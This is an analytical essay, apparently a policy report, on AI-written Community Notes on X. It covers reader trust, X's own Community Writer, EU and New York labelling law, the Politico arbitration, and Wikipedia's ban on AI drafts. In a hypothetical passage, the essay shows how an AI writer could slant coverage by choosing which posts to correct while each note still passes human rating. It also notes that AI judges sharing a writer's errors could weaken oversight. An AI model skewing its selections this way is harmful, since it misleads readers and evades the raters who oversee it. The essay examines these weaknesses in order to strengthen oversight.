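- Readers accept the right of a politically mixed crowd to decide.
- Readers do not mind that an AI wrote a note, as long as people approved it.
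- Whoever decides on the notes, and sets the rules for deciding, is independent of whoever writes them.

### The crowd or the explanation

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether readers respond to a note's crowd source or to its explanation. They showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans, balanced between left and right. One group saw only the posts. The other three groups each saw a different kind of fact-check on the misleading posts: a short warning from expert fact-checkers, a short warning from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining the problem. Participants rated how much they trusted each fact-check and how misleading each post seemed. The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where a "point" is 0.01.

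| What came with the misleading post | Average trust in it | Rise in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warning | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community warning | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

After adjusting for differences between people and posts, Drolsbach and colleagues found that participants trusted the notes 4.8 points more than the expert warnings, and the community warnings 1.3 points less than the expert ones. The notes and the community warnings both came from the community, but only the notes included an explanation, so the gap of about six points between them must be due to the explanation.

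This is awkward for Li and colleagues, because the writer produces the explanation. But raters may still have contributed to the result. The experiment used only notes that users with different viewpoints had found helpful, so raters had already removed the poor explanations. In Twitter's December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the bridging method were more persuasive than notes chosen by the old rule, which suggests that this kind of selection matters.

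Raters can therefore increase trust by picking good explanations, even if readers never think about who the raters are. This is fairly encouraging for AI notes, since a good explanation should still increase trust when a program drafts it. But it is a weaker claim than Li and colleagues make, because if raters matter only for choosing well, any evaluator that chose equally well would earn the same trust.

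The experiment also offers little evidence that a crowd can win over people who distrust experts. Trump supporters gave the notes an average rating of 0.58, compared with 0.68 from Biden supporters. The notes' advantage over expert warnings shrank to 2.3 points when Trump supporters judged fact-checks of misleading posts that favoured their own side. No participant saw a full explanation written by experts, which might have done at least as well as the community notes.

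### Who people think should decide

Pan and colleagues studied legitimacy more directly. They showed American Facebook users posts with decisions about whether each should stay up. They randomly described each decision as the work of paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants found expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms. Earlier research had led the researchers to expect the most support for juries, which are independent of the company and represent ordinary users.

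Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. This suggests that the bridging algorithm may also protect Community Notes by hiding notes that one side strongly opposes, so that fewer readers see a decision they dislike. People who believed the Los Angeles vote rumour, for example, never had to read any of the fifty-one notes correcting it. People who wanted a correction also had reason to be unhappy, but a missing note is much easier to overlook. DiResta similarly writes that the consensus requirement makes the programme seem more legitimate, while well-supported corrections on partisan subjects often fail to appear. Some of the programme's legitimacy may therefore come from not showing the notes most likely to provoke objections.

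Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 for *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They asked participants to suppose that they disagreed with a decision about whether online content was harmfully misleading, then asked how legitimate the decision-maker was. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical decision-makers on a seven-point scale, answering questions about trustworthiness, fairness and the right to decide.

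| Who decides | Estimated legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Basic juries of ordinary people were rated between the experts and the algorithm. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but even Republicans preferred experts to a basic jury. Participants in this much larger study also rated experts highest, which is reassuring because Pan and colleagues had only 100 participants.

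Martel and colleagues also found that juries gained legitimacy when they were larger, when they represented the nation or were balanced by party, when members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when members discussed the content with each other. The best juries were seen as being as legitimate as the experts.

Community Notes has some of these features. Its algorithm requires approval from people with different viewpoints, and many notes get dozens of ratings. But its raters are volunteers rather than a representative sample, and they usually rate alone. The algorithm assesses them by their past ratings and does not test their knowledge. The evidence supports letting a mixed crowd decide, but Americans do not seem to prefer a crowd to experts just because it is a crowd.

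Participants in both studies judged simple decision-makers, but Community Notes has several parts. AI writes many of the notes, people rate them, and a company maintains the formula that combines the ratings. People may consider this system about as legitimate as an expert panel if they see it as a large, balanced jury, but closer to the coin flip if they see it as Elon Musk's AI correcting people on his own platform.

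### When readers know that an AI wrote the note

Many people probably trust a fact-check less when they know it came from AI. Martel and colleagues cite research in which warning labels from fact-checkers were the most effective, followed by labels from the public and then labels from AI. They cite another study in which people trusted moderation less when they could see that an AI was doing it.

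Human oversight may reduce this penalty. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study also compared the four processes in their own words. They regarded algorithms as impartial but accepted their decisions only under certain conditions, such as human oversight. These comments support the idea behind Community Notes but do not show how much trust oversight would restore. The study also concerned algorithms that make decisions, while AI writers only propose notes.

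The penalty may not apply to everyone. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025) argues for using AI fact-checks with Republicans, who often distrust human ones. If they dislike fact-checkers because they suspect political bias, a machine might seem fairer.

In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks helped readers more than ChatGPT's did. But ChatGPT made mistakes and was often unsure, so the experiment does not show how well the same fact-checks would have worked under a person's name.

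Raters on X provide some evidence from real use. They can see which notes AI wrote, because the rating form identifies them in purple text. In Li and Bakker's study, they still gave AI notes better average ratings than human notes, though the advantage was much smaller among raters on the right. Few of the suggestions on collaborative notes objected to AI writing them. The label evidently does not prevent raters from rating AI notes well. But these raters have chosen to keep rating on a programme full of AI notes, and other readers may be less tolerant.

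None of these studies directly tests the claim by Li and colleagues, because none showed ordinary readers a labelled AI note and told them that a politically mixed crowd had approved it. A direct test would use notes that raters had already approved and vary only what readers learned about them. One group would learn nothing about a note's origin, a second would learn that an AI wrote it, and a third would learn both that an AI wrote it and that people who usually disagree had approved it. If Li and colleagues are right, the third group should trust the notes as much as the first group does.

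Many people who read notes on X may not know that an AI wrote them. Miller and colleagues report that the purple text appears on the rating form and on the page with a note's details, but they do not mention it appearing with the note under a post. A January 2025 screenshot in the study by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues shows a note under the heading "Readers added context they thought people might want to know".

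A label saying that readers added context was fair when people wrote nearly all the notes. Above an AI-written note, it would be accurate only in the sense that readers had approved the context. Someone who saw the label could easily think that another user had looked into the post and written the correction. Her trust would then depend partly on a mistaken belief about the author, and she might lose it if she learned that a program wrote the note. Continued trust in notes is therefore weak evidence that readers do not care who drafts them, unless they know who does.

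### From thousands of writers to one team

When X launched the AI scheme, it announced that "the world can create AI Note Writers", The Week reported. Li and colleagues had also imagined an open competition, in which many developers would submit notes and raters would reward the most helpful ones. Outsiders joined, including Young, the MIT researchers and DiResta.

Eight AI accounts wrote just over half of the notes on display in May 2026, and Indicator concluded that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The R Street Institute, which had studied the data up to March, said the AI accounts belonged to a few operators whose identities were unknown. It warned that they could introduce a consistent slant, and that the public would see fewer notes if one of them stopped. It suggested that X reward or require transparency from AI writers.

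The largest operator of AI writers turned out to be X. In the autumn of 2026, Miller and colleagues described X's Community Writer, and DiResta and two Indicator journalists reported that its six accounts now wrote most of the notes displayed. AI writers run by hobbyists and researchers submit less than a tenth of all AI-written notes. If the Community Writer was already working on a similar scale in May, most of Indicator's eight accounts must have belonged to X.

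The disclosure changes how to read an earlier claim by Keith Coleman of X, who told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" and cited the growing number on display. Coleman also co-wrote the Community Writer paper with five others. Raters approved each displayed note, so the number is evidence that people found the notes helpful, but it also depends on how many notes X submits. If raters approve 9% of the Community Writer's notes, X can double the number on display by submitting twice as many, even if people value the average AI note no more than before.

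A few enthusiasts have always written a large share of the notes. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, and the top 7.5% have written half. These figures may include AI writers. They probably also include an automated account that a security firm used to flag phishing links, which Indicator identified in 2025 as the programme's most prolific contributor. Concentration among human writers alone may therefore be lower.

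Even so, the two kinds of concentration differ greatly in scale. At least 134,525 people or programs have written their first note since the start of 2024, so the top 1% contains more than 1,300 accounts and the top 7.5% more than 10,000. Those 10,000 accounts wrote half of the helpful notes, whereas a single team now writes more than half with six accounts.

Thousands of writers have different interests and blind spots, and most of them can leave unnoticed. The Community Writer's accounts share models and filters, so one flaw can affect a large part of the programme. X could also switch them all off. If it did, the public would see fewer corrections than in August 2025 until other writers filled the gap, because the number of notes shown from everyone else is now about 84% of the total before AI writers joined.

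Most of the Community Writer's lead over its rivals comes from the number of notes it can submit, rather than their quality. DiResta found that about 9% of its notes succeed, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues found that it had a higher success rate than other AI writers when they excluded notes with too few ratings, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

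| Role | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes most of the notes on display | Volunteers | X's own team |
| Decides which notes appear | Contributors | Contributors |
| Sets the rules for writing and rating | X | X |

X does not choose contributors' ratings, so in that sense they are as independent of the main writer as they were before. But X once only ran the programme, while other people wrote the notes. It now also submits more notes than any other writer. Arguments for the programme that depend on a variety of independent writers are therefore much weaker, while those that depend on independent raters largely still hold.

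The disclosure is good news in one respect, because X is easier to hold to account than anonymous operators writing half of the notes would have been. X is a known company with published code. People can now ask it about particular failures, though they also have to consider the company's other interests.

### X's defence

Miller and colleagues present the Community Writer as an ordinary participant that had to pass the same admission checks as other AI writers and faces the same quota and scoring algorithm. It fetches posts and submits notes through the public interface and runs separately from the company's internal systems. The team has released its code and a list of the accounts it has used. According to the paper, the founding principle of Community Notes is still that "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X".

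Outsiders can check much of the claim about control because X publishes the algorithm and its data. When Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated the scores, they found no displayed note that scored below the threshold under the models they examined. If X were routinely forcing its own notes onto posts, some should have stood out in that analysis. This is strong evidence that human ratings determine what appears. Few other platforms allow such a test.

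Every writer faces the same quota and scoring, but the rules on training and access put outside developers at a disadvantage. X bans training foundation or frontier models on its content, so an outside developer can give a leading model instructions and examples but cannot train a rival to CN Grok on Community Notes data. Outsiders also have to pay for access that X's team gets for free.

The number of accounts also matters, because the daily limit for each account would have prevented the Community Writer from submitting all its June notes with one or two accounts. Miller and colleagues explain that having several accounts lets them test new features while keeping a reliable version running, and they indicate that other operators may also have several. But few hobbyists could afford to produce enough notes to reach the daily limit on six accounts.

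Equal treatment also depends on who writes the rules. The paper describes both the system that governs all AI writers and the AI writer that does best under it. Its six authors may have designed the quota with only the raters' time in mind, and the quota's logic is sensible. But X's team knows the rules thoroughly, can change them, and is judged by how many helpful notes the programme shows. A rival who thinks the formula favours large operators can study the code but cannot vote on it. In a 2024 version of the project's public instructions, X told outside programmers that it was more likely to accept changes to the documentation alone.

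### The owner's interests

The conflict of interest matters more because X's owner, Musk, has a stake in what the notes correct. He often posts about politics and, as DiResta recounts, helped to spread the claims of rigged vote-counting in Los Angeles. Tom's Guide's *X is letting AI bots write fact-checks* points out that he has publicly criticised Community Notes when it conflicted with his views. He had also promoted some of the false midterm claims that NewsGuard found without notes, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

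Both people and AI writers proposed corrections of the Los Angeles rumour, but these stayed hidden because raters disagreed about them, so the missing notes do not show that X protected Musk. The bridging algorithm would probably have produced the same result if somebody else had owned the company. But a reader who sees no note under one of Musk's posts cannot tell whether raters disagreed or the company favoured him, and now has more reason to wonder.

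Musk also has influence over the model. Social Media Today reported in 2025 that he had called Grok's sourcing "terrible" and promised an overhaul after the chatbot relied on sources he distrusted. The publication speculated that X might allow AI writers to use only Grok's data. X did not impose that restriction, and outsiders have built AI writers with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But X's own writer, which uses Grok, now submits most AI notes. A change in Grok's sources could therefore affect more than half of the notes on display.

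Raters protect against slanted drafts, since a note needs approval from people on both sides, but they offer less protection against a slanted choice of which posts to cover. Suppose two parties' politicians publish 1,000 misleading posts per party, and raters approve 10% of the notes they see. An AI writer that covers all of one party's posts and half of the other's would end up with 100 approved notes on the first party and 50 on the second. All 150 could be accurate and have support from both sides, but readers would get the false impression that the first party misleads people more.

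This example is hypothetical, and other writers could cover the neglected posts, but it shows why approving individual notes is not enough to make the whole collection legitimate. X's public data would show the 100 notes and the 50, but not whether the writer had skipped the other posts because of their politics, because the evidence was thin, or because few people had seen them.

DiResta and her co-authors conclude that X has reclaimed much of the power it once meant to give to users. That seems right about which corrections people get to consider, but less so about which ones they finally see. In 2020 Twitter could label a post without asking anybody. Today X's team needs the approval of a varied group of volunteers, who approve only about one in ten of its notes, so a company would find it hard to push its own version of events this way.

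Outsiders can currently verify that people approved the notes on display, but they have to rely on X to explain why its Community Writer skipped other posts. X could make the remaining suspicion much easier to test by publishing a record of the posts the writer considered and skipped, with the reason for each decision. Outsiders could then compare how it treats Musk's posts with how it treats similar posts by other prominent accounts, and compare its treatment of the two parties in the same way. X already releases the writer's code and every submitted note, so this would be a modest extension of its policy.

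## When one editor signs off: newsrooms, Wikipedia and the law

Dozens of people may approve a note on X without any of them being accountable for it. In a newsroom, the decision usually belongs to one editor, who reads the whole draft, can rewrite it, and is accountable if it is wrong.

Editors have an advantage over raters who can only approve or refuse, because editors can rewrite. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 50 were wrong and reviewers missed one wrong draft in five. Raters have to throw away the 40 bad drafts they catch, even if each needs only a new date. An editor can repair those 40 and publish all 1,000 drafts. The 10 that were missed are still wrong, so the error rate is 1%.

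The disadvantage is that nobody checks the editor. An equally good second editor working independently would catch eight of the remaining ten errors. But a newsroom doesn't have to appoint one, and an editor who knows a colleague has already approved a text may read it less carefully.

Under its published procedure, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has three editors review each fact-check. A reporter researches a claim, writes the fact-check and suggests a rating. An editor goes through the draft with the reporter until they agree on the rating, then takes the draft to two more editors. The three editors discuss it with the reporter and vote on the rating, which is decided by two votes.

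This procedure relies on a reporter who did the research and can tell the editors whom she called and what she left out. A language model will also answer such questions, but its answers may be as unreliable as its draft. Three editors who read an AI draft therefore offer weaker protection than three who question a reporter, unless an editor repeats the research.

### A reading list with ten invented books

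In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The supplement gave the invented books plausible plots and attributed them to real authors. *Tidewater Dreams*, for example, was credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm* to Andy Weir. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same supplement.

The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, told the technology site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked its output, though he normally does. He had written the list for King Features, which supplies newspapers with ready-made pages. King Features said it had a strict policy against AI-written content and Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI. The Sun-Times then inserted the supplement without having its own editors review it.

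On paper, the list had a human author, a supplier with a strict policy and a newspaper's name on it, so each of the three could assume that another had checked it. Anyone who had looked up the titles in a library catalogue would have found the problem within minutes.

### Article 50(4) of the AI Act

In the European Union, the difference between real and nominal review now has legal consequences. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if both a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

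The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act before that date, changed only one Article 50 duty, and only for systems already on the market. That duty requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Publishers got no extra time, though they don't have to label text they generated before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

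The Act leaves "human review" undefined, so much depends on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared less than two weeks before the rule took effect. They define the three terms as follows:

- Human review is a deliberate examination of the text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts.
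- Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority in practice.
- Editorial responsibility is the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. Readers must be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

Under the guidelines, a spelling check, an automated check or a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content does not count as review. An editorial policy is not enough by itself, so King Features could not have relied on its ban. The publisher also loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

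The exemption is a little odd, because an editor's review does not change who wrote the text. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, the label is supposed to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The exemption makes more sense if readers mainly need to know whether somebody takes responsibility for the text.

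### What publishers have to document

The code is voluntary, but organisations that sign it can use it to show that they comply. News organisations already subject to editorial standards under media law may rely on their existing procedures. Any other signatory that wants the exemption must have a policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and gives their role and contact details. The policy must also describe the measures and staff the signatory devotes to review. Signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts.

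In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists argued in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* that the documentation duties in the draft code directly interfered with editorial freedom, which both countries protect in law. The final code largely meets this objection, since established newsrooms can carry on much as before.

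But if nobody records individual reviews, a regulator will struggle to tell an article that an editor checked for half an hour from one she approved in ten seconds. Readers know even less, because an AI text that qualifies for the exemption carries no label. MJRC's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026) outlines a study of this gap that will compare what European newsrooms say they do with what their audiences can see.

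By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). They included the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, and several Greek news sites. X had not signed either part of the code.

### Whether crowd ratings could pass the test

Many AI-written notes on X seem to fall under Article 50(4) because they give the public facts about elections, health or crime. The "deployer", the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use an AI system, must label them. X's own team runs the Community Writer, so X is probably the deployer for most AI notes. A platform that only carries other people's AI text is not a deployer, so the duty to label other notes would fall on the people who run those AI writers. Hobbyists may be exempt because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Being an American company does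 not exempt X if it foresees that people in the EU will read the notes.

X could then avoid the label only if someone held editorial responsibility and contributors' ratings counted as human review or editorial control. The guidelines' examples of adequate review include review by editors, academic peer reviewers and public officials, but not by crowds.

One can reasonably argue that ratings are human review, because more than one person can carry out a review, many notes get dozens of ratings, and raters do judge a note's substance, often strictly. But raters don't need to know the subject or open a link, and they judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is accurate. If human review requires at least fact-checking, X would have to show that some raters of each note had checked its facts, and X's data don't include that information.

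Ratings are even less like editorial control, because raters can collectively approve or reject a note but can't change it. Collaborative Notes come closer because contributors can suggest changes, but Grok decides which to adopt.

The editorial responsibility requirement is harder to meet, because nobody holds that responsibility for a note. X could take it on by accepting legal responsibility for every AI note that raters approve. But it would then want the power to block some notes, and the programme would lose the independence that is supposed to make it legitimate.

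X therefore probably has to label the Community Writer's notes on matters of public interest when it shows them in the EU. A few words above the note would be enough. X already identifies AI notes on the rating form and on the page with a note's details, but under the guidelines, a label does not count if readers can easily miss it or have to look for it in a menu.

DiResta's AI writer might be treated differently because she approves each draft herself. If she checks the facts and publicly accepts responsibility for the notes, they could qualify for the exemption. Her notes go through the same ratings as the Community Writer's, so the legal difference would come entirely from her work before the vote.

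### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) originally required a human worker to review any news content created in material part by AI, who could approve, deny or modify it before publication. Lawmakers later dropped this requirement. The bill would also have required employers to tell staff how they used AI and protected jobs.

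The final version, as amended by the New York State Senate, only requires labelling. News content that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI must carry a conspicuous notice at the top. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to order a publisher to stop.

The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so an editor could avoid the label by writing enough of the text herself. In the EU, she would have to check the facts to avoid it. The same text could therefore need a label under one rule but not the other.

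| What the editor did with the AI draft | EU, if someone holds editorial responsibility | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | No label | Label |
| Rewrote most of it without checking the facts | Label | Probably no label |
| Checked the facts and rewrote most of it | No label | Probably no label |
| Corrected the spelling | Label | Label |

The European rule seems better on this point, because readers have more reason to care whether somebody checked a fact than whether somebody reworded it.

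The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, as The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reported in June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). By early December there was no report that she had done either. The bill would take effect 60 days after she signed it.

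Hochul may still veto the FAIR News Act despite the votes for it. On 20 November she vetoed another AI bill that had passed almost unanimously, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections, partly because it covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower in that respect, but it regulates the press, which American courts protect strongly.

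Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a compulsory label forces news organisations to take a position on a public controversy. He also fears that officials could use court orders to interfere with critical coverage. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, supports more regulation of AI but doubts that editors can tell when its use becomes "substantial". The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the requirement would burden the smallest outlets most.

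Several media unions support the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, points out that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. In TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, called the bill a "first legislative step" towards accountability. But a label would not give an editor the time or authority to correct a draft, as the original bill had at least partly tried to do.

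### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico, an American news organisation, already had enforceable AI rules in their union contract. Management had to give 60 days' notice so that the union could bargain over new AI tools, and humans had to oversee technology that took over tasks, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. Talking Biz News reports that AI-generated content also had to meet the same editorial standards as human reporting.

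The dispute concerned two products whose output no editor reviewed. "Live Summaries" published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and vice-presidential debate. "Capitol AI Report-Builder" produced policy reports for paying subscribers under Politico's brand.

*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that, by the union's account, the arbitrator found Politico had placed the summaries prominently on its homepage, without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. The union also alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred, and credited political actions to the wrong people. It said Politico then removed errors quietly instead of publishing corrections.

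In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico had not given proper notice, bargained or provided the required oversight. In 2026 management agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, the NewsGuild announced.

Most of the published detail comes from the winning side, but it is hard to dispute that the products were shut down. The case is the clearest example of an enforceable promise of human oversight. Publishing without oversight was itself a breach, so the staff did not have to prove that a reader had been harmed or that each error was serious. But the ruling came more than a year after the convention, too late to help the people who had read the summaries at the time.

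Politico had no editor in the process, so the arbitration did not test how good the oversight has to be. The case would have been harder if management had assigned an editor but given her thirty seconds per summary. That arrangement would satisfy a contract that only required a human in the process, but probably not the European guidelines.

### Why Wikipedia refuses AI drafts

Wikipedia editors can usually change an article without anyone's approval, and other volunteers check the changes afterwards. If an editor pastes in AI text without reading it, one of those volunteers will be the first person to review it.

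In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete a page immediately, without the usual seven-day debate, if an AI model evidently wrote it and no human reviewed it. Administrators look for signs that any reviewer would have removed, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to publications that do not exist.

In March 2026 the site went further and prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model for a first draft of a translation if they know both languages well enough to check it.

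Editors gave two main reasons for the stricter rules. AI text often breaks Wikipedia's basic policies, above all the requirement that sources support what an article states. It also takes seconds to produce but may take hours to check, so a few careless people can take up many editors' time. Even copy-editing with AI is risky, because a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

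Wikipedia's ban covers even AI text that an editor has reviewed thoroughly, which would need no label in the EU. Wikipedia probably loses some good articles as a result. But a newspaper knows who its editors are and can discipline them, whereas Wikipedia's editors are often pseudonymous, and other volunteers cannot tell whether an editor who claims to have reviewed a text carefully really did. X has a similar problem and responds with its quota. Wikipedia has no similar way to discourage careless drafting, so a ban is a reasonable choice, although it cannot stop a careful editor who leaves no trace of the model.

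### Blame without control

All these rules assume that a reviewer makes AI text safer. But in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist of technology Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

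One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had left them little practice handling. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that treat those mistakes separately from the system that led to them.

If an editor needs 20 minutes to check a draft properly, she can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If her managers send her 100 a day, she has less than five minutes for each, so she will either hold up most of them or approve many that she hasn't checked. If she approves them all, her managers can say that a human reviewed every draft, and her name will be on the ones that turn out to be wrong.

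Buscaglia's case fits this description only in part. He could have checked the titles, and he admitted that he should have. But King Features and the newspapers had also chosen to publish pages that their own editors had not checked, and King Features still ended its relationship with him. He deserved a good share of the blame, but it fell most heavily on him even though he had the least power over how the supplement was produced.

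Ben Green makes a broader case against human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage officials to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight helps agencies justify flawed tools and shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

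This argument is weaker for fact-checks than for many government decisions. An official who reviews a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime cannot look up the answer, but an editor can open the source and see whether it contains the figure in the draft. Automation bias may make her less likely to check, but with enough time she can usually find out whether the draft is right.

A publisher can answer much of the objection by making sure the editor has that time, knows the subject and can refuse a draft without being punished for the delay. The European guidelines cover knowledge and the authority to refuse. The code comes closest to covering time, since it requires some signatories to describe the staff they devote to review, but it doesn't limit how many drafts each editor handles. Politico's contract gave staff a way to challenge management, which neither the guidelines nor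 the code provides.

None of the three requires a publisher to show that its editors catch errors, which is Green's main demand. A newsroom could test this fairly cheaply by planting known errors in a sample of drafts, counting how many its editors catch, and removing the rest before publication. If editors missed half of the errors when given five minutes per draft and a tenth when given twenty, managers would know that the faster pace let through five times as many errors.

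Managers should also be accountable for how many drafts they assign to each editor. The European guidelines allow the publishing company to hold editorial responsibility, so the law does not require assigning it to the most junior editor. If the company holds it, managers have a reason to consider how many drafts an editor can read.

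## Whether AI should share in the decision

When editors are overloaded or raters are scarce, it is tempting to let a language model do some of the judging. On Community Notes, software already discards most AI drafts before anyone rates them, but a note can reach the public only through people's votes. Sharing that decision with AI could mean giving raters a tool that helps them check a link, letting a chatbot answer the public without anyone's approval, or something in between.

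### What waiting for people costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of leaving the decision to people. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied posts from the spring of 2025 on which users had consulted Grok. When one of these posts got a helpful note, the note took a median of 21 hours. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% once a post carried a note. If a false post would otherwise collect 1,000 reposts, a note that arrives after the first 800 prevents 46% of the remaining 200, or 92, while one that arrives after the first 200 prevents 368.

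AI drafting shortens only part of the wait, because human raters typically take hours more to reach a verdict. An AI judge could reach one within minutes.

Models may also weigh evidence more carefully than hurried volunteers. Wu and colleagues found that people judging health notes often mistook a fluent style for accuracy. In their alternative procedure, raters first check whether a note's sources are relevant, then whether the note represents them correctly, and only then whether it helps the reader. A model can follow these steps for every note, while a volunteer who spends a minute and a half on a rating will probably skip some.

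AI votes could also relieve the shortage of ratings, but that shortage explains only part of the backlog. When raters disagree about a note, AI votes can change the result only by outweighing some of the human votes. An AI judge would very probably have approved the corrections of the Los Angeles vote rumour, but publishing them would have meant overriding the disagreement among raters that kept them hidden.

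### What people would give up

The first objection is about consent. X tells the public that users decide which notes appear, and volunteers have given their time on that understanding. Americans surveyed by Martel and colleagues also considered a computer algorithm a less legitimate judge than even a basic jury of ordinary people. X could announce a change and ask contributors to accept it, but it could no longer make the same promise to readers.

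AI judges may also share the AI writers' mistakes. The Community Writer already uses versions of Grok both to draft notes and to filter them. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts are wrong and the filter catches 15. An independent judge that catches three-quarters of wrong notes would let through only one or two of the remaining five, but a judge that tends to miss the same errors as the filter could approve all five. Miller and colleagues do not measure how much their writers' and filters' errors overlap, so their paper does not establish which case is more realistic.

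The third objection concerns training. The Community Writer's models learned from what people had approved. If AI votes were added to the record, later models would learn partly from what earlier models had approved, and when AI judges shared a mistake, their votes would look like public approval. X could label the AI votes and leave them out of the training data, but that would not fully solve the problem if AI also determined which notes people saw, because people can rate only the notes they see.

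### Two models argue, and a person decides

The smallest step would be to leave every vote with people and give them better help. Li and colleagues proposed having one model criticize a note by looking for misrepresented sources and contrary evidence, while another defends it. The rater would read both sides and decide.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this kind of debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time by design. Participants judged each claim before and after the discussion.

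| Participants | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, which is encouraging for a system that needs approval from both sides. It also made people with mainstream views less likely to abandon a correct answer, which happened in 8.6% of their debate sessions and 22.9% of their sessions with a single adviser.

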